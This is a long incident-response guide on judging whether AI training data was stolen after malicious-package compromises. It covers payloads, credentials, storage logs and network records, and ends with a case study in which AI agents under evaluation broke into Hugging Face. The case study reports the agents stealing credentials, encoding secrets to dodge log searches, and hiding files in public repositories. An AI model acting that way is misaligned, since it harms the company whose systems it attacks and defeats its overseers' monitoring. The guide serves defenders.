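Taking the payload apart can show an analyst which files it looks for, how much it will send and where it sends it. For example, the PyTorch team found that the malicious torchtriton package collected the machine's name, environment variables (settings that often include passwords), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent the data out disguised as lookups of internet addresses, and could only upload files smaller than 99,999 bytes.

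A 500 MB shard of training data is about 5,000 times too large for that limit, so torchtriton couldn't have sent any of the example company's 480 shards. If an engineer had kept individual conversations as files in the home folder, at an average of 40 KB each, the payload could have taken at most about 1,000 of the 6 million. The company can work out these firm limits on the automatic theft without any network logs. However, a thief could have used the SSH keys later to fetch more.

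The March LiteLLM payload searched more than a dozen files and folders, including `~/.aws/`, `~/.kube/` and `~/.config/`, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI software. Many unrelated programs store their settings in `~/.config/`, so its contents differ from one machine to another. The payload then bundled and encrypted what it had found. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* reports that it used AES-256, which encrypts and decrypts data with the same key, and then encrypted that key with the attackers' RSA public key. Only someone with the matching private key can recover the AES key, so a victim who had recorded the entire upload would know its size and time but couldn't read its contents.

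Torchtriton also encrypted its uploads, but its victims could tell from the code alone the most it could have taken. Victims of the March attack had to reconstruct the bundle. The best way to do this is to restore the captured disk to a machine with no network connection and run only the part of the payload that collects files. The result is an estimate, because files may have changed since the theft and some secrets existed only in memory. If someone captured memory while the payload was still running, the image might contain the AES key, which would decrypt a recorded upload. Few companies will have both the memory image and the recording. Some victims had another chance to find out what was taken in August, when a security company obtained a large collection of files stolen in the campaign.

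An analyst can't learn from a package's code what the attackers sent later. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* describes how the March malware left a back door that regularly contacted the attackers' servers for new instructions. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that October's version similarly started a background program that once an hour looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the credential stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code was on that server.

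In principle, the attackers could have sent a bulk copying tool to one victim and nothing to another. A machine that stayed online for three days would have checked in about 72 times, and the published package would look the same whatever the machine received. Downloaded code may survive in memory or on disk, which is another reason to capture both before anyone cleans up. If neither is available, responders can determine what the original payload was built to take, but can't rule out that the attackers used it to take something else.

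Responders also have to analyse the file that was installed, because the public source code may not contain the malicious code. Singh found that the malicious files were missing from both LiteLLM's public source code and the source archive on PyPI. The only suspicious difference in the archive was a line with an instruction to include a folder called "cook".

### How quickly thieves use stolen keys

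Payload analysis cannot show what a thief does with the keys afterwards, and the thief may start using them very soon. The October release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on the 21st. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it at 13:23. Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, so a company that reacted as soon as PyPI froze the release had less than three hours before those attempts. Most companies would have heard later, and users could still download an infected Docker image for almost an hour after the freeze.

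LiteLLM had even less time. On 10 October, the intruder took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, and that evening used it to run jobs that extracted two engineers' tokens. Both engineers had permission to change the code.

Jensen and Wang report another sign that these intruders wanted computing power more than data. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the intruders mainly looked for keys to paid AI models. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. This makes bulk theft of training data less likely in the October case, but it doesn't reduce the exposure, because a key that can run a model may also be able to read a storage bucket, and the next person to use it may want the data.

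Thieves often pass stolen credentials on to others. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP made money by selling what it stole or by working with extortion and ransomware groups. In July the FBI warned that people connected to the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original compromise. The Trivy attack also compromised an Amazon account belonging to the European Commission. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the thieves had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data. For comparison, the example company's entire dataset might compress to around 80 GB.

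### From one job into the wider network

Responders who examine only the machine with the malicious package may miss most of what the intruder could reach. While helping victims of TeamPCP, Google's responders saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the wider network. Such software is a convenient starting point because a gateway like LiteLLM holds keys for many AI services.

The payload sometimes begins this movement itself. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* lists spreading through Kubernetes, software that distributes jobs across a cluster of machines, as one of the March malware's three stages. If the stolen credentials allowed it, the malware started privileged jobs on the cluster's other machines. Such a job can typically read a machine's disk, including data that another team's training run has cached there. Responders should therefore check whether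 the infected job had permission to start others. If it did, the assessment should include every machine in the cluster until that machine's records show that the malware did not reach it.

The list of credentials should also include secrets that are not stored in any file, since a search for passwords on the disk would miss them. The October payload requested the keys for the machine's role from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies running machines with their credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes separate attacks on LiteLLM servers in which Wiz saw attackers extract the master key from the running program.

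Each credential may lead to others, as it did at LiteLLM. Only the master key had leaked in May, but it opened a system that contained the account owner's token. That token allowed the intruder to add build jobs, which could read the engineers' tokens and those for several internal systems. Responders have to follow such chains until the newly found credentials give no further access.

### What the thief could read at the example company

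Hour 0 for the example company is when the poisoned package first ran. The training job was still running when the company learned of the problem, and responders isolated the machine at hour 66. They listed everything the malicious code could have used, based on the captured disk and memory.

| Means of access | Training data within reach | When it stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the machine, no credential needed | Cached shards and the tokenized copy on a shared disk | Hour 66 |
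| Temporary credentials of the training role | All 480 shards in the main bucket | Hour 72 |
| Experiment-tracker key | 10,000 logged conversations | Hour 67 |
| Code-repository token | A few conversations printed in notebooks | Hour 67 |
| Temporary credentials of the build role, obtained with the repository token | The raw export | Hour 68 |
| Model-platform token | No datasets, but private checkpoints | Hour 69 |

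Anyone with the repository token could start build jobs, which ran under a role that could read the raw export. A simple check would have missed this and marked the export as safe, because the training role had no permission to read it. A thief could have copied the method used at LiteLLM and added a build job that passed on the build role's credentials. The company therefore has to treat the export, its most sensitive copy of the data, as exposed until hour 68.

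The exposure window runs to hour 72 because the responders overlooked the training role's temporary credentials when they isolated the machine at hour 66. Isolation stopped the malicious code from sending out new credentials, but each set lasted six hours, so a set sent out just before then would still have worked from anywhere on the internet. Amazon lets an administrator reject all of a role's credentials issued before a given time. Doing that at hour 66 would have prevented anyone from using stolen credentials to read the bucket after that. In the six extra hours, a thief could have downloaded the entire dataset eleven times.

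To fill in the middle column, responders need the permissions as they were during the window. Someone may have tightened them since, and the cloud provider's management log normally lists such changes. Besides the role's own permissions, access depends on any rules set on the bucket and, for encrypted files, on permission to use the right key. Amazon and Google both offer tools for testing whether a given role may read a given file. These tools work best with a copy of the old settings and may not take every rule into account.

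The times in the last column should come from the systems that rejected the credentials, because a key may keep working for months after someone decides to revoke it. If nobody can establish when a credential stopped working, its exposure window should be treated as still open.

The table lists every copy in the company's inventory except the labelling firm's extract. No credential in the training job or the build system gave access to the firm's storage, so the company can record that copy as out of reach in this incident. For every other copy, the company now knows which identities to look for in the access logs and which hours to check.

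## Reading the access logs of the data stores

Cloud providers keep an administrative log in addition to the object-read log. It records changes to the storage, such as a new bucket or a new rule about who may read it. The administrative log is always on, but the object-read log is normally off until someone at the company enables it. A responder who finds many entries in the right bucket's history for the right dates, but no reads, can therefore wrongly conclude that nobody read the data.

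### What is on by default

Amazon's CloudTrail service produces both kinds of log. It keeps administrative events for 90 days without any setup, but according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, this history never includes object reads. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says that Google Cloud always writes the administrative log but records object reads only if the customer has turned on that log. Microsoft's Azure generates read logs automatically, but *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs* explains that nobody can view them unless the customer has chosen somewhere to send them. If the customer hadn't done so before the theft, the entries are lost.

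Google Cloud's log entries for reads arrive fastest, within seconds according to its *Usage logs & storage logs*. Customers can keep these entries for 1 to 3,650 days, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*.

| Object-read log | On by default? | Usual delay | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, CloudTrail data events | No | About 5 minutes | Until the company deletes the log files |
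| Amazon, server access logs | No | A few hours | Until the company deletes the log files |
| Google Cloud, Data Access logs | No, except for the BigQuery database | Seconds | 30 days unless the company changes the setting |
| Azure, resource logs | No, until the company picks a destination | Minutes | Whatever the company sets at the destination |

Amazon S3 reads can be recorded in two logs, the server access log and CloudTrail, and the server access log is the weaker one. Its entries may arrive late, twice or never, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". CloudTrail is faster, and customers can use a digital signature to check its files for tampering. The server access log has no such signature, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*. But AWS describes delivery as best-effort for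 both logs. A company that has both should compare them, because a read missing from one will probably be in the other.

CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials, so a thief's attempts to use a disabled key appear only in the server access log. CloudTrail does record the refusals if responders instead block a stolen session with a permission rule, as the example company could have done at hour 66.

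Because of the delays, the last search should run at least a day after the exposure window closes. It should also cover the day before and the day after the window, since Amazon files the entries by date and can file one from just before midnight under the next day.

Even if logging was on, it may have covered only part of the data. Amazon lets customers save money by logging only certain folders or types of event, and a log limited to writes looks the same as the log of a bucket that nobody read. On Google Cloud, a responder with the ordinary log-viewing role can't see object reads and needs a second role, Private Logs Viewer. A quick search for the training job's own reads can catch both problems, because if those are missing, a thief's reads would be missing too.

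If the log was off, responders should switch it on at once, because a stolen credential that they haven't found may still work. Amazon's server access log may record only some requests for the first hour after that.

Companies often leave read logging off because of the cost. ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* objects to the common advice to turn everything on, since companies also pay to store and analyse the entries. That objection is reasonable for a bucket with billions of small files, but it hardly applies to sharded training data. Amazon charges $0.10 per 100,000 events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, so logging six passes over the example company's 480 shards would cost less than a cent. If each of the 6 million conversations were a separate file, logging the same six passes would cost $36.

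### Dataset hubs

Hubs that host datasets give their customers much less information about access. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* describes an administrative log, available on paid team plans, of changes to membership, repository settings and billing. Another feature reports how many bytes each member of an organization has downloaded and the date of their last download, but Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* notes that it doesn't record which repositories or files they downloaded. The feature counts only traffic through Hugging Face's content delivery network, and the company keeps the figures for 90 days.

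The hub also counts downloads per repository per day. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, these counts don't distinguish between users, and a log of individual requests, with users anonymized, is an add-on to the most expensive plan.

A company without the add-on can still combine the two sets of figures. If a member's access token leaked, that member's total rose by 240 GB, and the private dataset's download count went up on the day of the member's last download, someone probably used that token to take the dataset. The member may have downloaded it for work, so someone has to ask them. On GitHub, records of who copied a repository disappear after seven days, while most other events last up to six months, according to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*.

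### The fields that matter

Each read usually has an identity attached, typically a role and a session. On a rented Amazon machine, the session name is normally the machine's own ID, and it stays the same when a thief uses the machine's credentials elsewhere. A download to a laptop in another country therefore appears in the log under the training machine's ID. On Azure, the log does not identify anyone who uses the storage account's shared key or a signed link, as Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* points out, so investigators have to rely on the source address and client software.

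The source address is usually the most useful field. If the company reads its bucket through a private endpoint, a direct connection between its own network and the storage service, Amazon itself adds the endpoint's ID to each entry, so a thief outside the network can't fake it. Without an endpoint, many machines may share one public address, which identifies the company's network but not the machine. When an Amazon service makes the request, the field contains only the service's name, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. Google removes the address and the user's email from the entries for some browser downloads.

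The client-software field names the program that made the request, such as Amazon's command-line tool or a particular programming library. A training job normally uses the same library and version throughout, so an unfamiliar name under the same role is good evidence of a second reader. A familiar name does little to rule out theft, because the program reports its own name and a thief can change it.

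The number of bytes returned shows how much of a file someone read. Amazon's server access log records the bytes sent and the full size of the file, and AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* includes a query that totals the bytes and counts the distinct files for each address. CloudTrail records bytes for some operations, including ordinary reads. According to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*, Azure's log records the size of each response and, for a partial read, the exact range of bytes. Google's audit entries generally lack a byte count, so responders need the separate usage logs, which must also be enabled.

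Cloud logs use Coordinated Universal Time, while a company's job records may use local time. If investigators miss a two-hour difference, a job's own reads can appear to have happened when no job was running.

### Routes that a search for reads misses

An intruder can have the storage service copy a shard directly into another bucket, even one in a different account. Amazon logs this as `CopyObject`, so a search for `GetObject`, the name of an ordinary read, won't find it. The shard's contents never pass through the machine that made the request, so the copy hardly shows up in byte totals either. Google logs each copy as a read and a write, and the read entry includes the receiving bucket's name. In an older advisory, the Cloud Security Alliance criticized Google's log for not distinguishing between kinds of read, which meant theft could pass as normal use, but the receiving bucket's name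 does distinguish copies from other reads.

An intruder who makes training files on Google Cloud public can hide every later read, because the audit log stops recording who reads them. The administrative log still records the permission change. Amazon's CloudTrail does record anonymous reads, provided that object-read logging is on.

Signed links let anyone who has the link read a file for a limited time. On Amazon, a thief can create one with a stolen key without contacting Amazon, so no log records its creation. When the link is used, the log shows a read under the role whose key signed it. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025) describes a similar gap on Azure, where creating an ordinary link leaves no log entry, but requesting the key for a user delegation link does. Every read through the same link is logged with the same hash of its signature, so investigators can group the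 reads even if they came from many addresses. The paper also reports that Azure's Storage Explorer program can list files with an account key and then download them with a signed link, so one visit may look like two.

A replication rule tells the storage service to copy files automatically to another bucket, possibly in another account. The copying runs under a separate role, so a search for the stolen role shows the intruder creating the rule but not the copying itself. On Amazon, a new rule covers only files added afterwards, and copying existing files takes a separate batch job. A rule added during the exposure window might therefore copy the shards the example company adds next month but not its current 480.

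An attacker can take a disk snapshot less visibly by downloading it than by sharing it with an outside account. Amazon has an interface for downloading a snapshot piece by piece, and it classes these downloads as a separate type of data event. Logging for that type is off by default, and turning on logging for bucket reads doesn't enable it.

If the raw conversations are in a database, the thief can export whole tables to a bucket. The administrative log normally shows the export job, but individual queries appear only in the database's own log. Google's BigQuery is the exception, because its data-access log is on by default.

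Some of these routes keep working after responders have revoked every stolen key. Replication rules and permissions granted to outside accounts last until someone removes them. An Azure link signed with an account key works until it expires or someone regenerates the key, whereas an Amazon link stops working when the credentials that signed it do. To close the exposure window, responders therefore need to list every administrative change that the compromised identities made during it and reverse the ones that nobody can explain.

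### What decryption-key logs add

Some companies encrypt their files with a key held in a separate key service. The storage service must then call the key service before it can return a file, and the call is logged. Amazon treats these calls as administrative events, so it keeps the records for 90 days by default. A company that never switched on object-read logging may still have a list of which role had which shard decrypted, and when.

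The list from the key-use log has no byte counts, and it usually gives the storage service's name instead of the reader's address. Under a cheaper Amazon setting, one request to the key service covers many files, and the entries name only the bucket. Buckets with Amazon's standard encryption, the default for new files since January 2023, produce no such entries. Google leaves its key-use log off by default. On Azure, one key normally protects a whole storage account, so the log doesn't show individual reads.

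### Comparing expected and observed reads

A thief using the training role reads the same files as the training job, under the same name. Investigators can still predict how many reads the job should have made and look for a surplus. If the job always fetches whole shards from the bucket, the prediction is

expected reads = runs × epochs × shards

where an epoch is one full pass over the data. During the exposure window, the example company's job made two runs of three epochs each, one after the other. Its loading software keeps shards on the machine's disk but fetches fresh copies for every epoch. The prediction is therefore 2 × 3 × 480 = 2,880 reads, or 1,440 GB.

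The object-read log shows 3,360 reads and 1,680 GB, all under the training role. That is 480 reads and 240 GB more than expected, which is exactly one copy of the dataset. One epoch reads the same amount, so the job may have repeated a pass after a failure.

The scheduler, which starts jobs and restarts them when they fail, keeps its records on a different machine, where the payload couldn't easily alter them. These records show that the second run failed at hour 45 and restarted a few minutes later. The disk had filled up while the job was saving a checkpoint at the end of its second epoch. Since the job saves checkpoints only at the end of an epoch, it had to resume from the end of the first epoch and repeat the second. A failure halfway through an epoch would have produced only about 240 extra reads.

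A restart explains the number of reads, but a thief could have copied the data on the same day, so investigators also have to check who made the reads. They group the log entries by source address, endpoint and client software. All 3,360 came from the training machine's private address through the company's endpoint, and all list the same version of the loading software. Each epoch took about nine hours, with a new shard read roughly every 68 seconds. The surplus reads run from hour 45 to hour 54, at the same pace and in the shuffled order the job uses for training.

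Copying the data over the internet at one gigabit per second would take four seconds per shard, so the reads would fall within about half an hour. They would most likely be in order of file name and come from an unfamiliar address. If the log had shown this pattern, the company would have confirmed that the data was exfiltrated.

In this case the repeated epoch is by far the better explanation, and there is no sign of an outside download in the bucket's log. Investigators would still need the network records to determine whether anyone copied the cached shards from the training machine.

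The raw export is easier to assess because no job was due to read it before the build role's stolen credentials stopped working at hour 68. Any read before then would need an explanation. The company finds no such reads in the bucket's log.

A company on Google Cloud can make such comparisons easier by having each job add its own ID to every request. Google stores the ID in the audit entry, so reads without a valid ID are easy to spot, but a thief who learns to copy a valid ID can avoid detection this way.

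### What spoils the count

Local caches cause the most dangerous error because they reduce the number of reads that training needs. Suppose the example company's loader had kept its files between epochs and runs. Training would then have needed only 480 reads from the bucket, and a thief's full copy would have brought the total to 960. An investigator who still expected 2,880 reads might see the low total and stop looking, although the thief had made half of the reads. The prediction therefore has to account for the loader's settings.

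Partial reads inflate the number of requests. Download tools often split a large file into pieces and fetch several at once. Amazon's command-line tool uses pieces of about 8 MB by default, so one 500 MB shard takes 60 requests and the whole dataset takes 28,800. Training software may also read only the part of a shard that it needs. An investigator who counted requests could mistake one download of a shard for 60, or count hundreds of small reads as hundreds of stolen shards.

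Requests that don't deliver a complete file also add log entries. Azure logs timeouts, requests it refused because the client sent too many, and replies that a file hasn't changed since the last read. If a connection breaks 300 MB into a 500 MB shard and the program starts again from the beginning, that shard accounts for two requests and 800 MB.

The total number of bytes sent is a more reliable measure of copying than the number of requests. A full copy of the data is 240 GB whether the thief used 480 requests or 28,800, and an empty reply adds almost nothing to the total. But the total doesn't correct for caching, and it leaves out copies made directly between buckets.

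Several machines may read the same shard during normal training. In a large job, each machine may read only its own share of the data, so a dataset of 480 shards of 0.5 GB each gets 480 reads per epoch in total. Some loaders instead have every machine read every shard and discard the records it doesn't need. With eight machines, that makes 3,840 reads and 1,920 GB per epoch, all legitimate. The job's configuration should show which method it used, and the source addresses in the logs can confirm it.

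Even a careful total of the data read can't reveal a small theft. If retries normally make the volume vary by 1%, the uncertainty on 1,440 GB is 14.4 GB, enough to hide 28 whole shards containing about 350,000 conversations. Sorting the reads by address is much more sensitive, because it shows even one shard sent to an unknown address.

### When nobody switched the log on

Without an object-read log, responders usually can't tell which files someone read or under which role. Other records may show roughly how much data left a bucket, which is sometimes enough to detect or rule out a crude theft.

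Billing records are a good place to start because providers measure traffic in order to charge for it. Amazon charges for data sent to the internet but not for reads by machines in the same region, so the bill can help distinguish an outside download from training, which a total of all reads can't. At the rate of $0.09 per GB that AWS uses in a sample query, a full copy of the example company's dataset would cost roughly $20. Nobody would notice that in a monthly total, but it would stand out in a detailed usage report for a bucket that normally sends nothing to the internet. A thief who rents a machine in the same region can copy the data there without adding to the internet traffic in the report. Usage reports are worth checking even if logging was on, since they may include requests missing from the server access log.

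Storage metrics, the running totals that providers use for performance charts, can show when data was stolen. Azure automatically records the volume of outgoing data every minute, broken down by type of operation and type of login. It keeps these figures for 93 days, according to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Metrics overview*. If the training job always logs in with its role, a burst of reads through signed links is suspicious. The volume includes traffic within Azure, so it doesn't prove that data left the cloud. Google also collects outgoing volume for each bucket automatically, but Amazon customers have to enable and pay for the equivalent.

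Fast thefts are much easier to see in these charts than slow ones. The example company's job reads about 0.44 GB a minute, and a thief copying the dataset in 32 minutes would add 7.5 GB a minute. Spread evenly over the 72-hour window, the same theft would add about 0.06 GB a minute, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

An automatic alert may also be available when the access log isn't. AWS's GuardDuty service checks object reads for unusual behaviour, including who made the request and from where. It receives these events directly from AWS, even if the customer keeps no log of them. A training role is unlikely to trigger an alert by reading a lot of data, but it might by reading from a new location. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that no data was stolen, since GuardDuty reports only activity it classifies as unusual.

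Last-access times help mainly with copies that nobody should have touched. If no job has loaded an old dataset version in months, a last-access time inside the exposure window is a strong sign that someone read it. Azure can store a last-access time for each file if someone enabled this beforehand, but it updates the time at most once a day. Amazon doesn't store one, but its automatic tiering can give a similar clue, because it moves unread files to cheaper storage and moves them back when someone reads them.

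Without an object-read log, the example company could perhaps have used its usage report to rule out a download of the full 240 GB to the internet, but not a copy to a rented machine in the same region. Its verdict for the bucket would therefore have stayed undetermined.

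## Reading the network records

Network records are the main evidence of whether someone stole copies of the data that no access log covers, such as the shards cached on the example company's training machine. They show how much data left a machine, when it left and which address received it. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the records rarely show what the data was. Responders have to infer that from those details.

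### What each record shows

Each entry in a flow log counts the bytes and packets (the small pieces into which networks split data) sent between two addresses over a short period, usually one to ten minutes on Amazon. Encryption hides none of this and barely changes the byte count. Packet headers add about 3%, so a full copy of the example company's 240 GB would appear as roughly 247 GB. Compression could reduce the total to about 80 GB.

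The large cloud providers normally leave flow logs off until a customer enables them. Even an enabled log can have gaps. Amazon marks periods in which it dropped some entries with `SKIPDATA`, and responders should search for that word before concluding that little traffic passed during an hour with few entries. They also need the log from the training machine's own network connection, because a log from the outer side of a shared gateway lists every machine under the gateway's address.

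Name-lookup logs, also called DNS logs, help identify the recipient. Before a program connects to a website, it usually looks up the numerical address for the site's name, and the log records which machine looked up which name and when. The name helps because thousands of websites can share one address. The log doesn't show how much data the connection then transferred, and Amazon's version omits lookups that its server could answer from its cache, so one logged lookup may precede many transfers. A program that connects directly to a numerical address leaves no lookup, which is unusual enough in most companies to be worth investigating.

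A thief can also hide data inside the lookups, as the torchtriton package did. Amazon's flow logs leave out lookups sent to Amazon's own name server, so only the name-lookup log would show this. Each lookup can carry about 150 bytes, so a 20 KB bundle of keys would need about 130, which are easy to miss, but a single 500 MB shard would need more than three million.

Some companies send all web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. For an encrypted connection, the proxy's log typically records the site's name, the machine that requested it, and the number of bytes sent and received. If the company has set up the proxy to decrypt traffic, the log can also include the full web address and the name of an uploaded file. Malicious code can bypass the proxy unless a firewall blocks every other way out, so responders should check the firewall's rules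 before relying on the log.

Gateway byte counters measure only how much data passed through a gateway in each period, but they often exist when no other network records do. Amazon collects them automatically for the gateways that connect private machines to the internet, and keeps hourly figures for 15 months. The minute-by-minute figures last only 15 days, so responders should export those first.

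### How much has to leave before it shows

The example company sends an average of 20 GB a day to the internet, with a standard deviation of 4 GB, so on about two days in three it sends between 16 and 24 GB. Sending a full copy of the dataset at one gigabit per second would take 32 minutes and add 240 GB to that day's total, putting it 60 standard deviations above average. Even a compressed copy would put the total 20 standard deviations above average.

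A 1% sample is only 2.4 GB, but it contains 60,000 conversations. It would raise an average day's total to 22.4 GB, and more than a quarter of ordinary days are at least that high.

The company has to choose a threshold before it can work out the smallest theft it could detect from the counters. Suppose it investigates any day whose total is more than three standard deviations above average, or 32 GB. If daily totals follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a theft of *x* GB pushes the day over the threshold is Φ((*x* − 12) / 4), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

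| Sent in one day | Conversations, if uncompressed | Standard deviations | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 GB | 6 million | 60 | Practically 100% |
| 20 GB | 500,000 | 5 | 98% |
| 12 GB | 300,000 | 3 | 50% |
| 2.4 GB | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 GB (one shard) | 12,500 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

A one-day theft would therefore have to include at least about 500,000 conversations for the company to be nearly certain of noticing it. If the thief compressed the conversations to a third of their size, the same 20 GB would hold 1.5 million. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation would catch a theft of the 1% sample about a third of the time, but it would also flag one ordinary day in six.

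Real traffic doesn't follow a bell curve closely, because backups and software releases occasionally produce days of very heavy traffic. The company should therefore also compare a suspicious day with its busiest ordinary days.

Responders can detect smaller thefts by looking at shorter periods. At full speed, the 1% sample of 2.4 GB would leave in about 19 seconds. An average hour's traffic is 0.83 GB, so the sample would nearly quadruple that hour's total. If hours varied independently, that would be about three standard deviations above normal, compared with 0.6 in the daily total. Splitting the traffic by machine and destination helps even more, since 2.4 GB sent to an address the company has never contacted is suspicious whatever the day's total.

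### When the log keeps only a sample

Operators of busy networks often log only a sample of packets to save money. If a log keeps one packet in 1,000 at random, the chance that it misses all *n* packets of a transfer is 0.999 to the power *n*. A credential-stealing payload might send about 20 KB, or 15 packets, and the log would miss all 15 98.5% of the time. A sampled log with no suspicious entries is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the credentials stayed inside the network.

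Bulk theft is very likely to appear in the same log. Transferring one shard takes about 340,000 packets, of which the log should contain about 340. A transfer of about 3,000 packets (4.4 MB, or roughly 110 uncompressed conversations) has a 95% chance of leaving at least one entry. Someone still has to notice the entry, which is much easier if the destination is unfamiliar.

If one packet in 1,000 was sampled, responders can estimate the size of a transfer by multiplying the sampled bytes by 1,000. With 340 sampled packets, the estimate will typically be off by about 5%. Before multiplying, they should check whether the provider has already scaled the figures. Google builds its flow logs from sampled packets but adds an estimate for the ones it missed, so multiplying again would greatly exaggerate the transfer.

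### Thefts that volume checks miss

A thief can keep each day's total looking normal by sending the data out slowly. Spread over 120 days, the full 240 GB adds only 2 GB a day, or half a standard deviation. Adding up the days makes the theft easier to detect, because the stolen amount grows in proportion to the number of days while random variation grows only with its square root. Over 120 days, the standard deviation of the total is about 44 GB, so the theft would raise the total by 5.5 standard deviations. But the company would expect to send 2,400 GB in that time without any theft, so a 10% increase in business would raise the total by the same amount.

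This matters less when the exposure window is short. The example company isolated its training machine at hour 66, so a thief who copied the whole cache at a steady rate over that time would have sent 87 GB a day, or 29 GB after compression. Even the smaller figure is more than seven standard deviations above normal.

Traffic to public services is harder to judge because training machines use many of them every day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* observes that such services have excellent reputations, so connections to them don't trigger alerts for suspicious domains. Responders can instead compare how much data a machine sends and receives. A machine that downloads a base model receives a lot of data and sends little, mainly acknowledgements that amount to at most about 2% of the download. If it sends gigabytes to a site from which it normally only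 downloads, responders should find out why. The security company Elastic also recommends watching for first-time connections to unusual destinations, particularly just after a program has encoded data or split it into chunks.

A transfer within the same cloud may never reach the internet gateway. If malicious code on the training machine uploads the cached shards to a thief's bucket in the same region, the traffic can take the same private route as the job's own checkpoints. The flow log then shows an upload to Amazon's storage service, but not whose bucket received it. The company can compare the amount uploaded with the amount the job should have saved.

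Network records don't show the theft when someone uses stolen keys to read a storage bucket from outside the victim's network, because the data never crosses it. Responders then have to rely on the storage service's records.

### What the example company's records show

The company's gateway sent 22, 17 and 23 GB on the three days when the infected machine was online, a total of 62 GB against an expected 60 GB. A full copy of the cache would have added 240 GB, or about 80 GB if compressed, so nobody sent all of it out through the gateway.

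The private route to the storage service needs a separate check. The job saved six checkpoints of 15 GB each, which should account for 90 GB of uploads. The flow log shows 91 GB after allowing for packet headers. The 1 GB difference is too small for a full copy of the training data, but it could include a compressed 1% sample, which would take up 0.8 GB.

The flow log samples one packet in 1,000, and the company can explain every destination in it. An unfamiliar address is therefore unlikely to have received more than a few hundred conversations. The payload almost certainly sent out the stolen credentials, but the log contains no trace of that transfer. A slightly larger upload to a familiar service could also have gone unnoticed.

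### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face had much messier records in July 2026. The intruder, a system of AI agents run by OpenAI models under evaluation, was active from 9 to 13 July and spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Most of these "failed" and "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026), so their number is a poor measure of how much data the intruder took.

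The reconstruction relied heavily on evidence from outside Hugging Face. According to the extracts skybrian published in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had used a third party's machine as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Investigators then matched these logs with the company's own platform records. This method is strong because each set of records can confirm or correct the other, but it can't reveal an action missing from both. Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions only as those it was able to recover.

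Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes an investigation in which a plain search of the logs missed most of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded them. After working out the encoding, the investigators found about four times as many, mostly access tokens. A company that stopped after the first search would leave most of the stolen secrets off its list and might close its exposure window too early. Searching recorded traffic for training data has the same weakness, since a customer's name won't appear as readable text in a compressed shard.

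Language models helped detect the intrusion, although Delinea reports that the system did not give the alert a high enough priority to page the on-call team. In the investigation, Hugging Face used models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another supplier.

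Anyone who uses a model this way needs to check its work, particularly the entries it marks as harmless. If a person rechecks 300 of those entries at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 17,600 is 176 actions, and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* puts the number of exfiltration actions at only 56, so a model could miss all of them and still pass the check. It is safer to have a person read every entry that involves a data store or an upload, however the model labeled it. An intruder may also be able to write text into the logs to mislead the model.

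### What Hugging Face's flow logs could exclude

Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder accessed five datasets containing solutions to two tests of AI systems' hacking ability. The intruder also read an internal database of the service that displays datasets. According to skybrian's published extracts, the only customer records read there were operational data connected with search queries. noze concludes that customer and partner data was unaffected. This slightly overstates the case because Hugging Face counts the five datasets as customer content.

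The database's audit log showed no changes from the compromised machines, and the flow logs showed no bulk extraction. A flow log can be very good evidence that no bulk extraction took place if it covers the database's own network connection. The number of bytes the database sent to the compromised machines is the most the intruder could have taken from it, however the data later left the company. If investigators had only a log from the internet gateway, they would have to find the theft among all the other outgoing traffic.

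"Bulk" is unclear without a number, though, and neither noze nor Delinea reports one. At the example company, an investigator could truthfully report no bulk extraction even if a thief had taken 60,000 conversations. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also warns against treating the finding as proof that no data was taken.

The agents clearly did steal some files. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories on Hugging Face's own platform where the agents stored them. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 objects listed there, including five files copied in full from Hugging Face's infrastructure and one file containing 55 sets of internal configuration settings. Uploads like these are small and go to a service that the company's machines use constantly, so a volume check is very unlikely to catch them. HiddenLayer's collection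 covers less than nine hours of the campaign, and some of it is encrypted, so it can't show how much was taken in total.

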